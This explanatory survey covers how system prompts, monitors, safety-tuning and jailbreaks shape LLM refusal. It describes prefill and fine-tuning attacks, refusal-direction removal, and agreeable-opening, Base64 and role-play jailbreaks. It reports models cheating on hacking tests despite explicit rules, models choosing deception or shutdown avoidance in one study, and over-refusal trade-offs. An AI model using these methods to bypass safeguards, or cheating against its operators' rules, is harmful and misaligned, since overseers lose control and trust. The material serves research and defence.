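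Models are much better at spotting a conflict between the system prompt and a user's request than at following the system prompt when that happens. In one test, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French at the end of the conversation. Gemma-4-31B kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When asked whether the request conflicted with its instructions, the same model answered correctly almost every time.

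Two kinds of monitor can help enforce system prompt rules without further training. An input monitor uses a second copy of the model, running alongside the first, to check only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority rule. If it does, the monitor restarts the reply with a warning. An output monitor checks the draft reply and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The output monitor cut failures on format and wording rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but it raised the typical waiting time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the output monitor also gave needless warnings on 21% of harmless requests in the tests involving secrets.

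An attacker who adapts is a harder test, and there is a theorem about how much an aligning prompt can delay one. When an attacking model revised its message after each failure, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, but GPT-5.3 broke the rule even with the warning in its context, so a better detector would not have stopped many of them.

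Anyone with access to a model's internals can instead directly adjust how much influence the system prompt has relative to the user's text. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next. In a typical failure, attention concentrated on the user's conflicting text, especially in the later layers. Their method finds the parts of the network where the user's instruction contributes more to the first token of the reply than the system prompt's instruction does. It then scales the system prompt's contribution up and the user's down.

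In one test with Llama-3.1-70B, this method raised obedience to the system prompt from 4.9% to 92%. Adding a sentence saying that the model must always follow the rule raised it only to 31.7%. The method requires specifying which two stretches of text conflict, which is easy in a test about English and French but harder in a long conversation about locks.

### What a stricter prompt changes

Suppose the shop's chatbot follows its system prompt but still helps the occasional burglar, so the shop writes a stricter rule. If the chatbot then refuses more harmful requests, either it has become better at telling burglars from customers, or it has become more likely to refuse everyone.

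Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two explanations. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA (for false alarms) the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

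is discriminability, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

is the criterion, which falls as the model becomes more willing to refuse.

In signal detection terms, a chatbot that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56, and a criterion (c) of 0. If a stricter prompt lowers c by 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged, the z values of both refusal rates rise by 0.5, to 1.78 and −0.78. The chatbot then refuses about 96% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones.

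Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on what share of requests are harmful. If the share is 1%, then for every 10,000 requests the stricter prompt prevents about 6 harmful answers and turns away about 1,160 more honest customers. To refuse 96% of harmful requests without turning away any more honest customers, the chatbot would need a d′ of about 3.06.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured whether real prompts change response bias or discriminability. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Each kind told the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask about unclear ones, rely on evidence, prioritise higher-level instructions, distrust quoted text, offer safe help, or process a text without following instructions in it.

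Each kind came at three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones included when to apply it, and the clearest added instructions for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten of the models received 850 requests, 600 harmful and 250 harmless.

The effect sizes below are partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1.

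| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on willingness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The kind of prompt affected models' willingness to refuse (measured by c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily) far more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′). All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the prompts to answer directly, with the average c falling from 0.553 to 0.302. At a d′ of 2.37, about the study's average, that shift raises refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for the vaguest to 0.363 for the clearest, but had no reliable effect on d′. On these figures, a deployer who spells out the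 rule in more detail mostly gets more refusals rather than better judgement.

The three leading models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Of the 28 requests that all the models shared, only eight were harmful, so under any one prompt a single changed reply moves the refusal rate on harmful requests by 12.5 percentage points. Eight requests are too few to rank these models or say much about how any one of them responds to prompts. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten models tested on the full set of requests, the kind of prompt had an effect of 0.360 on c and 0.063 on d′.

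A more serious problem is that the calculation counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. If a prompt leads the model to question a suspicious customer or offer a safe alternative, its measured d′ can fall even though the reply did no harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sorted replies into six types. Prompts telling the model to clarify raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, while refusal prompts raised the share of refusals only from 15.5% to 20.8%. So a prompt can change how a model handles a doubtful request, as well as how often it refuses. The sorting was rough, since a small model did it from the reply alone and one human checker agreed with 69% of a sample of the final labels.

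The models themselves accounted for most of the differences in d′, which suggests that a developer who wants better judgement should try to improve it through training. The work on GPT-5-Mini is consistent with this, since the retrained model made better use of a written safety policy without becoming less helpful. But training, too, can raise safety by making a model refuse more. When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks that penalised over-refusal, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

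### Cheap rules and cheating agents

Prompt rules are cheap and quick to change, and they can fit a particular use that the developer of a general model cannot foresee. A locksmithing college could use the same model as the shop but give it the opposite rule about opening locks, and neither would have to train anything.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a rule works when no user argues against it, falsely claims permission or tries other tricks. They gave 22 models from seven companies 23 puzzles from Cybench, a test of hacking skill in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The models could cheat by looking up published solutions on the internet or by searching the test's own files for the answer.

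Each model attempted every puzzle with no rule about cheating, with a plain three-sentence rule, and with a severe rule. The severe rule listed the forbidden actions, stated that the test was monitored and warned of automatic failure. The researchers wrote both rules by hand, with no automated tuning. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked the records, and a person decided the cases where their results differed.

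| | No rule | Plain rule | Severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Puzzles solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts with cheating through the test's files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

(The middle column leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which ended its sessions without doing anything.)

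A few sentences of text had a large effect without reducing capability. Models solved more puzzles honestly with a rule than without one, presumably because some models that would have looked up the answer now had to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 65% of puzzles with no rule and on none under the severe rule. Under the plain rule, its honest solutions rose from 8 to 20.

Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe rule. Qwen3 Coder Next cheated on 17.4% of puzzles in each of the three conditions. Each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could change a model's result on about four of the 23 puzzles. Most of the smaller differences between models could therefore be due to chance.

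The rules also worked much better against web searches than against searches of the test's files. Seven models searched the files under the severe rule, which explicitly forbade it, although they had never done so without a rule. In seven attempts under the severe rule, the model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then cheated. Kariyappa and Suh found similar failures, in which a forbidden reply followed correct reasoning.

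Kouremetis and colleagues recommend system prompt rules as a first layer of protection but would not rely on them alone. Whoever runs a test could also disconnect it from the internet, so that a model could not look up a solution even if it ignored the rule against doing so. This requires rebuilding part of the test, which most organisations running such tests had not done.

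## What safety-tuning changes inside the model, and what it leaves

Unlike a rule in the system prompt, safety-tuning changes the model's weights, so it could in principle destroy the capability it forbids. Counting refusals can't establish whether the capability is gone, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, or train it a little more and see how fast the old behaviour returns.

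### A wrapper over the old skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in models simple enough for the researchers to know what each one could do. In one task, they pretrained a small language model to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. The letter was nearly always a and hardly ever b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that all contained exactly one more b than a.

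This gives the model an easy way out. If f(x) is its existing count of the a's in string x, it can leave f alone and add one to the result. The fine-tuned model then computes

g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1.

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. The model did well on its new task only when the strings followed the one-extra-b pattern, as expected with a wrapper. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 of its neurons (the small computing units that make up a network), it went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. They could also recover the number of a's with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Fine-tuning usually produced a wrapper, but with larger training steps and data that offered no shortcut, it changed the underlying computation.

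An experiment closer to safety-tuning used models that write short children's stories. Researchers pretrained the models on stories with various features, including plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Finally, they trained both these models and a control model, pretrained on stories without twists, to write twists.

The most thorough of three fine-tuning methods cut the share of a model's stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist. (The control presumably scored above zero because the classifier that looked for twists makes mistakes.) But the fine-tuned model relearned twists faster than the control learned them. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of its stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported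 percentages are multiples of 1/16, so the samples were probably small, but the fine-tuned model also had an advantage in training loss, which fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

### The first few tokens

In a real assistant, the wrapper seems to act mostly on the start of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-tuned chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models. They ran each pair on the same harmful replies and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and small after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

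The chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions. Such an opening sharply reduces harmful replies even in a base model, which has had no safety tuning. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but starting each reply for it with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the figure to 2.1%. The same opening cut the Gemma base model's figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by apologising and declining doesn't usually go on to help.

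A little probability explains why this can pass for a strong prohibition. The chance that a model gives a harmful reply h to a request x is a product,

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token of the reply. Suppose an untuned model opens its answer to the burglar helpfully 70% of the time and, having done so, gives working instructions 90% of the time. The product is 63%. Training can bring this down to 0.09% by cutting the first factor to 0.1% and leaving the second at 90%. A count of refusals would look excellent, but anyone who got the model past its first token would still have a 90% chance of receiving instructions.

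Real models show a similar but less extreme pattern. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the tuned Llama-2 model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Standard safety-tuning only requires a model to begin its replies safely. The example refusals that people write don't show a harmful answer being abandoned halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's own replies open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise.

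The later tokens of an example refusal add little to the loss, and so change the weights little, because a base model already predicts a refusal after the words "I apologize, but I". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that when training starts from the base model and uses ordinary refusal data, most of the gradient (which determines how training adjusts the weights) comes from tokens up to some early point in the reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, adds that early tokens influence every later one, so the weights that produce them receive corrections from many parts of the loss at once.

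The formula for the best solution in reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a reply has begun harmfully and the reward model gives every continuation the same low score, this factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so the trained model chooses among the continuations exactly as the starting model did. To change this, the reward model would have to give higher scores to replies that recover from a harmful start than to those that continue harmfully, and such recoveries would have to occur often enough in training for the model to learn from them.

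Fine-tuning can also remove a shallow prohibition quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions again changed most in the first few tokens. Six steps are far too few to teach a model much chemistry, so nearly all the knowledge in those replies must already have been in the model.

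Safety-tuning may sometimes change something deeper. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that such experiments are compatible with shallow alignment in the models tested, but cautions that they do not show that post-training affects only style, or that it leaves a model's reasoning untouched everywhere.

### Making the prohibition deeper

If training never includes answers that start out harmful, an obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer are followed by a refusal. They trained the tuned Llama-2 model on these and, to preserve its normal behaviour, on its own earlier answers to harmless requests. DOOR, the alternative to DPO, uses the same kind of harmful-then-refusing example.

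The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Another attack uses automated search to find text to add to the request, and its success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Bach and colleagues extended safety-tuning by looking, at each position in a harmful reply, for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did, then training the tuned model to lower their probability further. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that safety-tuning shifts a model's whole style of writing but stops partway. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their method cut the success rate of the automated search attack from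 51.0% to 0.4%, compared with 1.6% for training on recoveries.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens, far longer than the five or 40 tokens above. When the opening was 500 tokens long, models trained on recoveries refused only about 40% of the time. Some decline was likely, since Qi and colleagues had trained on at most 100 tokens. Models could be trained on longer examples, but Zhang and colleagues object that this only moves the point of failure further along.

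Any-Depth Alignment relies on an accidental effect of safety-tuning. In training, refusals always come straight after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model learns to associate that marker with refusing. The method inserts the marker again at intervals during a reply and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens on a side branch. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues. A second version skips the branch and uses a probe to read the model's internal activity at the inserted marker.

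The probe version refused close to 100% of the time, even after up to 2,500 harmful tokens, on all the open models tested. It also cut the average success rate of several well-known prompt attacks from over 50% to under 3%, and rarely interrupted harmless replies. The signal at the marker grew clearer as a harmful reply went on, presumably because the model had more harmful text to process. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out.

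Most of the evidence about shallow alignment comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, many of them two or three years old. There is much less on large reasoning models. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open reasoning model, went from refusing almost all requests to less than 10% when they supplied 25 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, kept refusing after more tokens, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100. Inserting the marker brought that rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. On a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the marker alone worked less well, but the probe still worked almost perfectly. So the weakness isn't confined to old or small models. These tests don't establish how much a long chain of thought, written before the reply begins, changes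 where a model decides to refuse.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the start of a reply decides the rest, so they train a model to begin each turn with a short assessment of what the user wants and a one-word decision to comply or refuse, followed by the reply. Because the researchers know which training conversations are harmful, a simple program can reward the model for the right decision without a second model to judge the reply. When they inserted the refusal word themselves, the reply that followed was safe every time, even before this training.

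They aimed this at attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, against which Zhao and colleagues had made little progress. The table's figures for safe replies are averages over five sets of such conversations. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

| Model and treatment | Safe replies to attacks | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
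| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Part of the gain comes from a greater willingness to refuse. If we treat safe replies as refusals and XSTest refusals as false alarms, the Llama model's criterion c falls from about 0.52 to −0.24. Its discriminability d′ also rises from about 1.5 to 2.1, so the training seems to have improved its judgement too. These figures are rough because the harmful and harmless requests come from different tests. Refusing more than half of the harmless requests in XSB is still a serious drawback.

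### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also study what safety-tuning adds by examining a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

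Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations of chat models over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference to get a single direction for each model. When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most of 100 harmful instructions that it had almost always refused before. When they added the direction while the model read harmless instructions, it refused those.

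Removing the one direction that refusal depends on could not restore erased knowledge, so safety-tuning probably leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The experiment also means that a person who has a model's weights can turn off its refusals without training it.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, other researchers have since shown that a whole family of directions, forming a kind of cone, can control refusal. They have also separated a direction for harmfulness, which appears as the model finishes reading a request, from a direction for refusal, which appears just before it replies. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

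*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety, for missing information and for things the model can't do. Each kind has its own direction in the model's activations, but pushing the model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that all the refusals share a core, while smaller components affect how the model words them.

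### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusal

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, the share of its replies that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.

A fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but doesn't refuse. To find out which, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction-following data caused most of these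 increases. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly caused none, although maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

The team trained probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply, and measured separation by d′.

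At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, the models whose refusals had weakened had a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the rest. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to have less separation at that point, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models.

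On this evidence, a fine-tuned model still picks out the burglar's question as harmful while reading it, but retains less of that distinction by the time it starts to answer. The probe results aren't proof that the model uses the information they reveal. Cao and colleagues also turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so their results don't cover models that reason before answering.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found much the same with openly hostile training. Training on a hundred harmful examples cut the share of harmful requests that six models refused from more than 90% to 6% or less. Probes from the original models could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, usually well.

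They also examined three base models. A probe's score here is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The base models scored between 0.907 and 0.944, and their safety-tuned versions between 0.946 and 0.976. So the ability to recognise a harmful request comes mostly from pretraining, and safety-tuning attaches a refusal to it. (A classifier that only counted words scored about 0.84, so some of what the probes detect may just be vocabulary.)

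Safety training can help protect a model during later reinforcement learning, though, because a model that almost never produces harmful replies gives the process little to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports this effect in an environment where harmful behaviour could earn reward. Two base models with about seven billion weights learned to exploit the environment, while chat models of the same size mostly did not. According to the paper, whether safety training helps or harms depends on how the environment works.

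### Protecting and restoring refusal

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can restrict what the training changes. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. After training on the summarising task, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned the task almost as well. It gained less from training on maths problems, reaching 37.4% accuracy rather than 41.7%.

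Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the refusal directions instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples and watched its activations for harmful requests drift away from those directions, while the directions themselves also shifted. Their method leaves the original weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the activations. If h is an activation before the edit, h̃ the same activation afterwards, and P a projection that keeps only the part lying along the refusal directions, training adds a penalty proportional to

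‖P(h̃ − h)‖².

An edit unrelated to refusal incurs no penalty, so the model can still learn its new task. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates close to those of the original models and competitive performance on the tasks.

Freezing the layers where refusal happens did not protect the model when Lee and colleagues tested it against an attacker who could train all the other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that copying in the original model's activations would restore refusal by layer 18 of 32. They froze the first 18 layers and repeated the attack with a hundred harmful examples. After the attack, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and the damage now appeared in the layers above the frozen ones.

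Freezing did help somewhat. For all six models, a separate classifier flagged fewer replies as unsafe, and many replies now included legal or ethical warnings. Freezing also preserved refusal when only a little of the data was harmful. With 5% harmful examples, the Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but with 15% it refused at most 14%. Freezing is therefore useful to a company whose customers upload a few harmful examples by mistake, but a deliberate attacker can get around it by using more of them.

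Refusals can also come back after the damage. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the original chat model and write it into the weights of the fine-tuned one. If W is a matrix of weights in the chosen layer, they replace it with

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W,

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active when the model processes harmful requests. For an input x, the layer used to produce h = Wx. It now produces

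h′ = h + βr, with β = α · rᵀΠh.

The change therefore pushes the model towards refusal by an amount β that depends on the request. Πh and β are both large for a harmful request, and β should be close to zero for a harmless one.

They tested the method, SPECTRA, on five publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The search attack in the table is the same automated kind Qi and colleagues used. The last two columns cover harmful requests in each model's own field.

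| Fine-tuned model | Search attack, before | Search attack, after | Own field, before | Own field, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |

The repair worked very well on the Gemma models and unevenly on Llama-2. False refusals rose by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. An older method that adds a refusal direction without checking the request raised them by 94 points, which makes a model close to useless. The Gemma finance model improved most but also had the largest side effects, with 1.3 points more false refusals and a five-point drop on a test of yes-or-no questions.

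The original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a simpler version of the method, the original direction cut the search attack's success rate on the medical Llama model from 31% to 4%, while the model's own direction cut it only to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues traced the lost signal to earlier layers, which no longer passed on enough of it. The method needs separate settings for each model, and Chhabra and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to it could get around it.

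All of these protections work only if whoever controls the model wants it to refuse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune without a penalty on the early tokens, or remove the refusal direction, and nobody can make them run SPECTRA afterwards. The developer's safety-tuning still helps because many people will use the model unchanged, and companies that weaken the safety-tuning by accident can repair it. But safety-tuning by itself gives little protection against someone who wants to remove it and has a modest amount of computing power, because it leaves the dangerous capability intact.

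### Starting in pretraining

If a prohibition is fragile because it is trained in last, training it in earlier might make it more durable. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining for some models, after 20% or 60% for others, and never for the rest, which they trained only on safe text.

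After later fine-tuning on maths problems, the models given safety material from the start of pretraining, or from 20% of the way through, produced the fewest harmful replies under normal use. Before any post-training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. They may have seen too little harmful text to recognise harm, which complicates the idea of protecting people by keeping such text out of training. Introducing safety material early did not noticeably reduce general ability, although models this small have little general ability to begin with.

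Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them questions in which an AI could either act as its developers and users would want or do something bad, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the synthetic documents still cut the rate from 40% to 6%.

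The difference persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tested them with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the added documents. The effect persisted through later fine-tuning on harmless data. Adding the documents lowered average performance on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

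A developer can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Anthropic's use of documents about Claude's constitution works on a similar principle.

These questions had two fixed answers and concerned the model's own conduct, so the results give little direct evidence of whether it would refuse to help a burglar. Tice and colleagues also did not test the longer reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Later fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations too, and the models pretrained with the added documents were no more resistant to this than the others.

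## Why an adversarial prompt can outweigh a prohibition

Anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out its refusals. Most users can only send it messages, but messages have often been enough to get past the refusals. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media after its release. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) looked for what the successful ones had in common and proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Both come from the ordinary way of training a chat model, so patching one jailbreak at a time leaves them in place.

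### Competing objectives

Training teaches a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in normal use. An attacker makes them conflict by writing a prompt after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation or would break a harmless instruction.

In one family of attacks, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. In pretraining text, people who have just agreed to something seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the model tends to go on and answer. This attack uses an ordinary message to exploit the weakness in the first few tokens that Qi and colleagues measured. In another family, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

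To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues altered the attacks. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 forbidden requests with the agreeable opening and 2 with a neutral greeting in its place. It answered 8 with the style rules and none with those rules reversed. With so few requests, the difference between 7 and 2 could be chance, but the difference between 8 and none probably isn't.

### Mismatched generalisation

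Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety-tuning does, so a model learns languages, codes and formats that appear in none of the example refusals. Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, is the clearest case in the study. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but its safety-tuning probably contained no refusals of such requests. It answered 34% of the forbidden requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the question.

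The formula for the best solution in reinforcement learning shows how the two causes differ. For a prompt x, a harmful reply h and a refusal s, the tuned model's odds of harm are

[π_ref(h|x) / π_ref(s|x)] · exp(−m(x)/β),

where m(x) is the reward margin in favour of refusing that training has in effect taught the model for that prompt. Take the earlier example, with starting odds of 1.5 and a margin of 10β, which gave one harmful reply in about 15,000.

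Competing objectives mainly raise the first factor. If the wording makes the starting model 20,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse, the odds become 20,000 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.9, and the tuned model answers 48% of the time. Mismatched generalisation shrinks the margin. If only a tenth of the margin carries over to an unfamiliar code, the odds are 1.5 × e⁻¹, and the model answers 36% of the time. If an attack does both, the odds are 20,000 × e⁻¹, or about 7,400 to one, and the model hardly ever refuses. These numbers are invented, and the division is imperfect because training also rewards following instructions. But the factors multiply, which would explain why combinations of weak attacks can be so strong.

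### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, so the developers could already have trained their models against them. They tried 30 methods on each request, including a control that sent it unchanged, and labelled the replies by hand. The attacker could use only the chat interface.

| Method | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
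|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt from the web | 75% | 0% |
| Most elaborate combination | 94% | 81% |
| Best method for each request | 100% | 100% |

To check that they hadn't fitted their attacks to those 32 requests, they tested the three best attacks on 317 new ones, which they hadn't looked at before collecting the data. Both models refused all 317 when asked directly. With at least one of the three attacks, GPT-4 answered 96% of them and Claude answered 99%. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so the study measured how easily the attacks overcame refusals, not how much harm the answers could do.

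Every role-play attack in the table failed against Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless question asked in the same role-play, so it was reacting to the role-play itself. But other attacks succeeded on every request, because the training had not protected Claude from them.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix this. The usual training objective penalises a model for moving away from its base model, so some trade-off between safety and earlier aims remains at any size. Mismatched generalisation may get worse as a model learns more that safety-tuning has to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. For instance, a filter has to be able to decode Base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

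### What has changed since 2023

Developers now train models on the text of their policies and have reasoning models consider those policies before replying. They have also added separate classifiers. Anthropic's first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier doesn't have to follow the user's instructions or keep up a conversation, so competing objectives affect it much less than they affect the main model. It can still miss text unlike anything in its training data.

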